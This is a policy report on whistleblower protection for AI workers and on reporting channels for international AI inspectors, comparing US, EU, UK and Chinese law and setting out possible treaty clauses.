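*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, gathered with AI in mind, on who reports wrongdoing. It draws 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and 73 per cent took place in the United States. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. They gave a range where the facts were unclear. For example, they put the retaliation rate at 57 to 67 per cent because 17 of the 30 whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and the evidence on another three was unclear.

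| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | at least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The typical whistleblower was in their forties, well educated and doing well in a large organisation. Half first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported to an outsider. This suggests that many would have used an inspectorate's channel if one had existed. At least 43 per cent had feared retaliation, at least 47 per cent had felt social pressure, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act.

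At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for corporate fraud, which can go on for years, but many training runs take less than a year. Quarterly meetings with inspectors would help by giving hesitant employees a regular, safe occasion to speak.

Beri and Baker acknowledge several weaknesses in their sample. It contains only people whose reports eventually had some effect, so it can't show what separates them from colleagues who stayed silent. It is also so small that, even if the 30 people perfectly represented all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would fit a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent. And it favours famous cases, which probably explains why only four people sought anonymity, since unnamed whistleblowers rarely become famous. Two of those four were later exposed.

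The figure for moral motives needs similar caution. Whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled, and an advocacy group may prefer to list sympathetic ones. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they stood to receive large rewards. Half of them had developed stress-related health problems. The finding is plausible, but people who would expose fraud for moral reasons may not be willing to expose their own country, since some engineers on a secret AI project would believe that silence was the moral choice.

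### Whether to pay for reports

Only eight of the 30 whistleblowers appear to have had a financial motive, but this is weak evidence about whether rewards encourage reporting, since only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely more on a 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. The experiments had mixed results on whether payment weakens people's moral motives.

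The best-known working reward scheme is run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected because of their information and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker recommend a similar or larger share for AI, because whistleblowers in the best-paid jobs would be giving up a great deal. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The reward should always be smaller than the penalty, or the offender and the whistleblower could plan a violation together, pay the fine and split the profit.

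Giving whistleblowers a share of the penalty makes sense when a national authority fines a company. When a government violates a treaty, there is usually no fine to share, so the treaty's members would have to pay into a reward fund in advance. In 1961 Szilard suggested that the accused government pay the informant a million dollars tax free (more than $10 million today) and get it back if the information turned out to be wrong. A government that denied the charge would surely refuse to pay. Scher and colleagues included asylum for whistleblowers and their families in their draft instead of financial rewards, and mention the political objection that other countries would seem to be paying citizens to betray their own. Rotblat doubted that payment was wise, because he thought reporting should come from moral conviction and feared that money would attract false reports.

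On balance, the evidence favours rewarding people who report violations by companies. There is much less evidence on rewards for reporting violations by states, and a safe place to live would probably matter more to a defector than the size of the reward. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when someone else can confirm the allegation, which partly addresses Rotblat's worry.

### The odds that somebody talks

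Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, by Baker and colleagues' count. If each of n people has the same chance p of reporting in a year, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, 287 people produce a report with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. Twenty people produce one with a probability of only 18 per cent. The result depends just as heavily on p, which nobody has measured:

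| People who know | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 199 (authors listed for DeepSeek-V3) | 86% | 18% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 94% | 25% |
| 1,135 (Gemini 1.5) | over 99.9% | 68% |

These chances cover a full year. If the violation is a single run of 100 days, the chance that at least one of the 287 people reports it before the run ends is about 55 per cent, even at the higher rate.

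The assumption of independence makes all these figures too optimistic, because people on the same project work under the same conditions. Suppose the security service is as likely as not to watch the staff so closely that nobody will report, and that otherwise each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the probability of at least one report from 287 people falls from 94 to about 50 per cent. Employees may also stay silent because each expects somebody else to speak. A government can pick loyal people to work on its secrets, and tell most of them so little that they don't know they have anything to report.

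Biopreparat shows how far the simple formula can be from reality. It probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, excluding the military laboratories. If only half of them had known what the work was for, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year, the West would have received about 250 reports a year. Instead, it took about 15 years for the organisation's first known defector to come forward. Soviet scientists could rarely travel and had no safe way to contact an inspector, so this is close to a worst case. It is also a fair guide to what inspectors should expect from a closed state that refuses to let them meet its staff.

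### How inspectors would check a tip

A reporting channel open to anyone attracts many useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 whistleblowers received awards. Critics quoted by Beri and Baker say that the SEC's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff to sort through the tips. Rotblat foresaw a worse problem, that a government planning to cheat could flood the channel with hoaxes to discredit it.

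His solution was to ignore anonymous reports, investigate the people who made the others, and punish deliberate lies. Beri and Baker want people to be able to report anonymously, because fear of retaliation keeps potential whistleblowers silent. The routine meetings would satisfy both, because the inspectors would know who was speaking and could judge whether that person was in a position to know, while the employer would not find out. Beri and Baker also suggest reporting anonymously through a lawyer, which would preserve some of the same advantages.

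Screening alone can't settle whether a tip is true. Suppose an AI inspectorate receives 500 tips a year, of which five are true, and its analysts pass on 80 per cent of the true ones and 4 per cent of the rest. About 24 tips would get through, and only four of them would be true. A one-in-six chance of being true is too low to justify withholding a shipment of chips.

A good tip contains details that inspectors can check against other sources. If an electrician reports 20,000 chips in a warehouse outside a certain city, delivered in March, analysts can compare the story with satellite images, the chip register and power records. Governments can be misled if they skip these checks or explain away the results, as happened with an Iraqi informant code-named "Curveball". He described lorries carrying germ weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for war in 2003. Satellite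 images had shown a wall blocking the route he said the lorries used at one site, but analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

Inspectors still need to check claims from sources who have been right before. The exiles who were right about Natanz claimed in 2015 to have found another secret enrichment site, but outside analysts found that their photograph of its door came from a company's website. Governments can also use a truthful source's testimony selectively. In August 1995 Kamel told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq had hidden, but omitted his statement that the weapons had been destroyed.

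Checking a tip can put the person who gave it in danger. If only eight people know a warehouse's address and inspectors drive straight there, the government can narrow its search for the source to those eight. The inspectors could instead ask every employee the same question at the next round of meetings, or add the warehouse to a list of sites supposedly chosen at random. Both would help hide the source but give the operator more time to finish a training run there.

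## What protection AI whistleblowers have now

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, even using public facts. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. But the law had not changed, as *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out, so any other developer could still offer a similar contract.

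A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. A company that released a model knowing it could help someone make a biological weapon might have broken no law, and in most places could legally have fired an employee who reported it.

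That July, some OpenAI employees tried securities law instead. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that they argued, in part, in their complaint to the SEC that a company misleads investors when it fails to keep its public safety commitments. On that reasoning, employees of a company that had made no such commitments would have had nothing to report.

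### The rules compared

Lawmakers have since added some protections. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a frontier AI law that adds to the state's general whistleblower rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The EU has extended its 2019 Whistleblower Directive to cover breaches of the AI Act. The table gives the conditions for a protected disclosure, a report that a person cannot legally be punished for making.

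| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Belief needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, breaches of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, court order against retaliation, legal fees |
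| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers, weak security | Congress, federal officials, the employer | Reasonable belief | Job back, double back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone with a work connection, including contractors and volunteers | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, EU AI Office, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
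| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, listed regulators, others on stricter terms | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest | Uncapped compensation |
| China, several laws | Varies | Mainly breaches of safety, cybersecurity and AI service rules | Chinese authorities | No single standard | Confidentiality, ordinary claims for unlawful dismissal |

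### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 matters most in practice, because most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The section, as published in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers every employee in every industry, and it applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. That helps safety researchers, whose employers might otherwise argue that they were only doing their work. Its main limitation, also noted in the open letter, is that the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law or regulation.

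SB 53 partly addresses this problem by making more kinds of conduct illegal. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks state law, and any of its employees can report that under section 1102.5. The same is true if the company makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

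SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers that break no law, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who qualifies. A broad reading could include anyone working on information security, while a narrow one could include only a few members of the safety team. Contractors do not qualify, although developers often hire them to test models. An earlier draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

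The danger must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must cause it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that releases a model knowing that users can get it to plan cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. An employee's warning about that danger would not qualify because the damage is too small. If a person was directing the attacks, the warning would not qualify however large the damage.

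An employee who qualifies for protection has a fairly strong case in court. They first have to show that their report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

A developer can pay up to $1 million for breaking its safety framework, but the civil penalty for retaliating against the person who reported it is at most $10,000. That is less than a week of the median engineer's pay at Anthropic, which self-reported figures put at about $557,000 a year. The main deterrent is a lawsuit for lost earnings, which the employee has to be willing to bring.

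The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 have applied since January 2026, but the Attorney General's annual reports on disclosures do not begin until 2027, so nobody outside the state government can yet say how often employees have used the rules. LawAI doubts that officials could do much about a danger an employee reports if no law has been broken, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act in such cases.

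*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both states already had general whistleblower laws that cover dangers to public health or safety without California's 50-person threshold.

### The federal bill

No federal statute specifically protects employees of AI companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where it remained in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. In August Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the act's best chance of reaching a vote.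 In October three members of the House introduced a different bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come much closer than SB 53 to what the open letter asked for. It would protect anyone who reported a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and would set no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal model weights, which makes it the only American proposal here written with something like the security rule in mind. Employees could not sign these rights away. But Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would probably not cover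 concerns about highly speculative harms, or reports to journalists and watchdog groups.

A weak federal law that overrode state rules could also leave Californian employees with less protection, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Another pair of bills, introduced in 2025 and directly relevant to tracking chips, would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips, under a scheme modelled on the SEC's. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) notes that people who are not American citizens could claim the rewards. A warehouse worker in Malaysia who noticed smuggled servers would therefore have a financial reason to report them to the US government, though an American law could do little to stop a Malaysian employer from firing the worker.

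### Europe, Britain and China

In November 2025, the European Commission opened a tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the AI Office, without going through a national authority. But according to Cleary Gottlieb, the Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation covers reports of AI Act breaches only from 2 August 2026. Before then, a report might have been protected if it also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or personal data.

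The directive covers far more people than California's laws do, including job applicants, volunteers, suppliers' staff and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The 100-day training run in the opening section would be almost over by then, although three months is quick for a regulator. Like section 1102.5, the directive only protects reports about breaches of the law. This limit matters less in Europe, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

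British workers have had a version of the "right to warn" since 1998. They may report that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered", whether or not anyone has broken a law, and a contract is void insofar as it forbids such a report. But in a case about breaches of legal duty, a British appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. An engineer who thought a model had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster might not meet that test. The UK also has no general AI regulator, so the engineer would have to fit the concern into the remit of an existing regulator, such as the data protection authority.

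China has no general whistleblower statute. Its work safety law forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems, but lawmakers wrote it for factories and mines, and it may well not cover an untested AI model. The cybersecurity law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. The 2023 rules on generative AI let users complain to the authorities about services that break them. An engineer at a Chinese developer can therefore report some concerns to the authorities but has little specific protection against retaliation by the employer.

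### What a good law would add

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders find lawyers and money, published *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to what AI whistleblower laws should contain. The guide draws on standards from an American congressional office and from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Ganz and Koch are advocates, and they offer little evidence on how much each provision would increase reporting. But they identify several pressures that existing American laws do not remove.

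- **Contractors and volunteers.** Protection should extend to consultants, board members, job applicants, people who help a whistleblower, and outside firms that test models. Some of those best placed to notice a danger work for a developer without being its employees.
- **Visas.** Many engineers in the United States depend on their employer for the right to live there. A worker on the common H-1B visa who loses the job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave, while a retaliation case can take years. Ganz and Koch would grant temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe the reported conduct occurred. Only the federal government could do this, because states do not control immigration.
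- **Arbitration.** Employment contracts often send disputes to a private arbitrator, which keeps them out of open court. The guide would forbid companies to require this in whistleblower cases. SB 53 has no such ban, while Sayidali and colleagues say that the federal proposals do.
- **Confidentiality agreements.** Whistleblower rights should override them. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but many people will not know that a clause they signed is unenforceable. One AI employee, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, believed that going to the government would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed.
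- **Equity.** At Anthropic between 44 and 57 per cent of engineers' pay comes from equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year at the median. Courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost shares, but the guide wants the law to make this explicit.

Ganz and Koch also want fines set as a share of revenue and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. They do not recommend that the United States protect disclosures to the public, because that would be unprecedented there. The EU protects such disclosures in limited cases, for example if the danger is imminent.

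Even a law with all these provisions would work slowly. American aviation workers have had their own whistleblower statute since 2000, but according to Wilson and colleagues, the labour department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing employee. They propose letting AI whistleblowers go to federal court if the department has not decided their case within 180 days.

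### Trade secrets and bad-faith reports

Companies have a fair reason to worry about broad whistleblower protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a developer could obtain a rival's weights by hiring one employee who had access to them. A public report that explained how a model helps to make a weapon could itself be dangerous.

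Whistleblower laws usually protect trade secrets by limiting who may receive them. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Telling a competitor or a newspaper remains illegal. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials who pass on a report must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues argue that a whistleblower can often leave the secrets out. A developer's method of testing for biological risks might be a trade secret, but the fact that it found a serious risk may not be.

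The immunity from trade secrets lawsuits requires a suspected breach of the law, so it would not cover a secret disclosed to warn of a lawful danger. Section 1102.5 also has an exception for employers who act against staff for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An employee who gave a regulator secret training code might therefore be safe from a lawsuit but still lose their job. SB 53's own protection for covered employees has no such exception.

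Companies also fear false reports, particularly from employees who expect to be dismissed and want protection first. Requiring reasonable belief addresses part of this concern. Ganz and Koch's version would require that someone with similar expertise find the allegation believable in the same circumstances, so an invented claim would fail. It would not require a pure motive, since an employee with a grudge may still be right. A company can also defeat a claim by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway, and a court order under SB 53 does not stop it from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. The EU directive goes further and requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

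A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone was fired for breaching confidentiality or in retaliation. In October the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, saying they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few details. Twenty House Democrats then asked Sam Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

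Whoever is right, California's laws would do little to protect the researchers if their case depended on what they told METR. METR is a private non-profit, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. The accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September relies on such evaluators, and a law that protected conversations with them would make their oversight more credible.

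### An engineer and a skipped test

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on making chips run faster at a large frontier developer. The company promises in its published framework to test for biological weapons risk before every release. She learns from a colleague that the company released its latest model without the test to meet a deadline.

Her position is good, because the company has probably broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. If it also published a report claiming that the test took place, that is probably a second breach. She does not need proof, only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she would still have protection if it turned out that an outside firm had quietly run the test. How safe she is depends mainly on whom she tells:

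| Recipient | Is she protected? |
|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| The company's anonymous channel | Probably, though SB 53 guarantees access only to covered employees |
| California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| A federal agency | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| A journalist or an outside evaluator | No, under either Californian law |
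| The EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute | Not clearly |
| An international inspection body | Not clearly |

The safest course is to see a lawyer, then describe the missing test to the Attorney General without attaching any code or data.

Small changes in the facts would weaken her case. If the framework had never promised the test, skipping it would break no rule in SB 53. She would then have to report a danger, and as a chip engineer she is probably not a covered employee. A member of the safety team would be covered but would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger. That is hard to show when the company has skipped the test that would have revealed it. If the developer's revenue were below $500 million, it would have no duty to publish or follow a framework.

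No American law clearly protects a whistleblower who goes to a foreign or international body. SB 53 protects only reports to American officials or people inside the company. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying a country. She could argue that a foreign regulator counts, or that an inspection body is a "public body conducting an investigation", but she could lose her job if the argument failed. The trade secrets immunity covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers.

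She would have more protection in Europe. If she worked in the company's Dublin office, Irish law, which implements the directive, would protect a report to the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act. In London, British law could protect even a report to an international inspectorate, on strict conditions. She would have to believe that the information was substantially true and not be acting for personal gain. She would normally also need a good reason for reporting outside the company, such as having already told her employer, and a tribunal would have to find her choice of recipient reasonable.

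A report to California's Attorney General would not necessarily reach international inspectors either. SB 53 allows state officials to pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign or international bodies. The inspectors would probably learn of the skipped test only if the federal government chose to tell them.

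## Where protection stops: secrecy, borders and small teams

Employment law protects whistleblowers because a court can overrule the employer. If a Californian company fires an engineer for reporting a skipped test, a judge can order it to pay her. But if a government is running the forbidden project, the judge, the police and the prosecutor all work for the state that broke the agreement. An engineer who reports the project may also go to prison, and a right to back pay would do little to protect her from that.

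Even democracies treat people who expose companies very differently from people who expose the state. HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* contrasts the large rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers with several prosecutions for leaking state secrets. Chelsea Manning, an American soldier who gave military files to WikiLeaks, was sentenced to 35 years, which President Obama later shortened. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 45 months for leaking documents on drone strikes. In 2024 an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former army lawyer, to almost six years for giving journalists files about soldiers' conduct in Afghanistan.

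### What secrecy law would make of a report

Suppose an engineer learns that her government is secretly training a model above a treaty's limit, and she tells an international inspector.

Under the US Espionage Act of 1917, anyone who wilfully passes national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. A harsher section applies if the recipient is a foreign government or a foreign citizen, as most international inspectors would be, and the person passing the information has reason to believe it will help a foreign nation. The act has no public interest exception, and courts have generally refused to let defendants argue that they meant well.

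China's criminal law forbids giving state secrets or "intelligence" to any organisation or person outside the country, which would include an international agency. In 2001 China's highest court defined intelligence to include unpublished matters affecting national security, even if nobody has marked them secret.

| What she reveals | Risk in the United States | Risk in China |
|---|---|---|
| A company's training method | Up to 15 years if she knows it will benefit a foreign government | Up to five years, or more in serious cases |
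| Details of a secret state project | Up to ten years, or life under the harsher section | Usually five to ten years, with life or death in the gravest cases |
| Only that the project exists | The same, if its existence is secret | The same, if it counts as a state secret or intelligence |

American officials are not allowed to classify information to hide a breach of the law, but an engineer who acts on her own judgement that they have done so takes a great risk. Federal employees can take classified evidence of wrongdoing to certain cleared recipients, including some in Congress, but not to an international inspector.

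Secrecy law can also reach private laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent for controlling dangerous AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information on making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. It remains unclear whether the US constitution allows this, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. Scher and colleagues also mention the "deemed exports" rule, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can require an export licence.

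If governments used such laws to enforce a research ban, the ban would be harder to verify. An engineer could commit a crime by showing the forbidden research to a foreign inspector. The treaty would need an exception for disclosures to inspectors from the start.

### Watching the staff and their families

A government can make reporting violations dangerous before it prosecutes anyone. Americans with security clearances have to disclose many of their foreign contacts and get approval for private trips abroad. Many Chinese state employees have to hand over their passports. A project's managers can log who opens each file, or give everyone a slightly different copy of a document so that a leaked copy identifies its source. The routine staff meetings that Baker and colleagues propose would not help, because a secret project would not send its staff to them.

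An engineer who escapes abroad may leave behind parents and siblings whom the government can punish. Chinese authorities detained relatives of several Uyghur journalists who reported on Xinjiang for Radio Free Asia from Washington. MIRI's draft agreement extends its protection to family members and close associates for this reason. The protection would be hard to enforce, because a government can punish a whistleblower's brother by refusing his business a licence without mentioning the whistleblower's report.

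### Asylum, extradition and human rights

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion. An engineer still working in a secret laboratory in her own country does not qualify. Once abroad, she would have to show that she faced persecution, and her government would say it was prosecuting an ordinary breach of secrecy law. According to HKS Student Policy Review, such claims could succeed on the ground of political opinion, but Scher and colleagues think the convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement. A new treaty should settle this in advance, because few people will risk their lives if their protection depends on a disputed reading of the convention.

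Extradition law gives some protection, since most extradition treaties exclude political offences, and espionage is a classic example. But prosecutors can add a charge for an ordinary crime. The American charges against Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency in 2013, included theft as well as offences under the Espionage Act. A government can also bypass extradition, as Israel did when its agents abducted Vanunu in Italy.

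The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so an engineer from one would be fairly safe from extradition in the other, but politically it would be the worst place to go. HKS Student Policy Review points out that Snowden's asylum in Russia let the American government portray him as a Russian asset, and suggests that UN bodies coordinate asylum more neutrally. An engineer living in a neutral country would also be a more believable witness to a treaty violation.

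Human rights treaties give whistleblowers broad but weak protection. Curran's *International Human Rights Protections for Whistleblowers* relies mainly on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to share information "regardless of frontiers". Article 19 also allows restrictions for national security. An individual can complain to the committee that oversees the covenant only if the state has accepted an optional protocol. The United States has not accepted the protocol, and China has not ratified the covenant.

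UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who monitor particular rights, can take up a complaint about any country, but they can only write to the government and publish the exchange. Curran considers this mechanism effective, but although it may embarrass a government, it cannot get anyone out of prison.

The UN Convention against Corruption has 191 parties and an article on protecting people who report offences. But it covers only corruption, so it would not protect someone who reported a secret training run. Even for corruption, the UN's crime office found that 70 per cent of the parties had not developed strong enough protections, according to HKS Student Policy Review.

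A court with real authority can also struggle to protect a whistleblower. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Iacob Guja, whom Moldova's prosecution service had fired for giving journalists letters that suggested political interference. The service reinstated him and soon dismissed him again. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

### What a treaty could add

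The most ambitious model is the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty to abolish nuclear weapons that the United Nations circulated in 2008 and governments never adopted. It contains the duty to report that Rotblat wanted, which would override national security laws and employment contracts. Nobody who reported in good faith could be arrested or tried for it. MIRI's draft for AI voids confidentiality agreements that would block a report, forbids retaliation and obliges parties to offer asylum. An AI treaty would need clauses like those in both drafts, though some would hold up better than others.

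A right to contact the agency would show engineers that the treaty's members regard reporting as legitimate, but engineers could not safely rely on it alone. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaty obligations do not bind American courts until Congress turns them into law. The right should cover the facts inspectors need to find a violation but exclude model weights and training code, because otherwise a spy could claim its protection.

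Each party would have to legalise contact with the agency by amending its secrecy, trade secret and export laws before it received any benefits, such as chips. This is the most useful clause for the effort it takes, because the agency's lawyers could read the new laws and object to loopholes before anyone had to rely on them. The American law on chemical inspections has such a loophole, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A government could still ignore its own law in secret, but it would have trouble describing a lawful report as treason.

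**Immunity for good-faith reports.** If the accused government's courts decide what counts as good faith, the immunity may be worthless. The nuclear draft lets a convicted person appeal to the international agency, whose decision would be final. The United States and China would be very unlikely to give a foreign body that power. Prosecutors could also avoid the clause by charging the engineer with another crime, such as tax fraud. A more realistic version would require the government to notify the agency before prosecuting anyone known to have made a report, and to show an independent panel evidence of the other crime.

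The nuclear draft also allows leniency for people who confess to a violation before the agency learns of it from someone else. An AI treaty should copy this, since the people who know most about a secret training run will usually have helped carry it out.

**Safe passage and resettlement.** Other countries can take in a whistleblower without the violator's help. In the United States, a 1949 law allowed the admission of up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. Getting the whistleblower out of the violator's country is harder. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, spent almost seven years in Ecuador's London embassy because Britain would not let him leave the country. A government hiding a violation has even more reason to refuse. Safe-conduct papers would therefore mainly help people already abroad, for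 example at a conference.

MIRI's draft makes it a breach to retaliate against a whistleblower or to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authority. Another party could demand an explanation, and the accused state would have to acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days, which is fast enough to help someone in detention. But because the Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding about its own treatment of a whistleblower.

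A more serious flaw in MIRI's draft is that it requires the technical body to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's tip would go to the Chinese government, and the details might identify her even with her name removed. The draft should exempt whistleblower reports from the sharing rule and let a small, separate unit hold the names.

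International bodies may also fail to keep names secret. Curran describes a 2017 letter that a UN special rapporteur sent to the UN about allegations by staff of its human rights office. The staff said the office had told China that 13 named activists and dissidents planned to attend UN meetings. An engineer deciding whether to trust a new agency would want to know who inside it could see her name.

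Payment is the most contentious addition because, as Scher and colleagues warn, it may look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The suspicion would be stronger than usual in AI because a resettled engineer could work for a rival developer. Members could address this suspicion by resettling people in countries without frontier developers and barring them from frontier work for a few years. The agency would then have to support them, because few engineers would otherwise give up both their country and their profession.

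### Small teams and automated research

Even perfect legal protection would fail if nobody on the project wanted to report it. Baker and colleagues say that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. They quote David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A government might need only a fraction of these people for one secret project, and could choose them for their loyalty.

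If 200 people know about a violation and decide independently whether to report it, each needs only a 1.1 per cent chance of doing so in a year for the inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of hearing from someone. With 20 people, each would need an 11 per cent chance, and with five, 37 per cent. Higher rewards and safer channels might raise a typical employee's chance from 1 to 2 per cent, but they are unlikely to raise it to 11 or 37 per cent for members of a hand-picked team.

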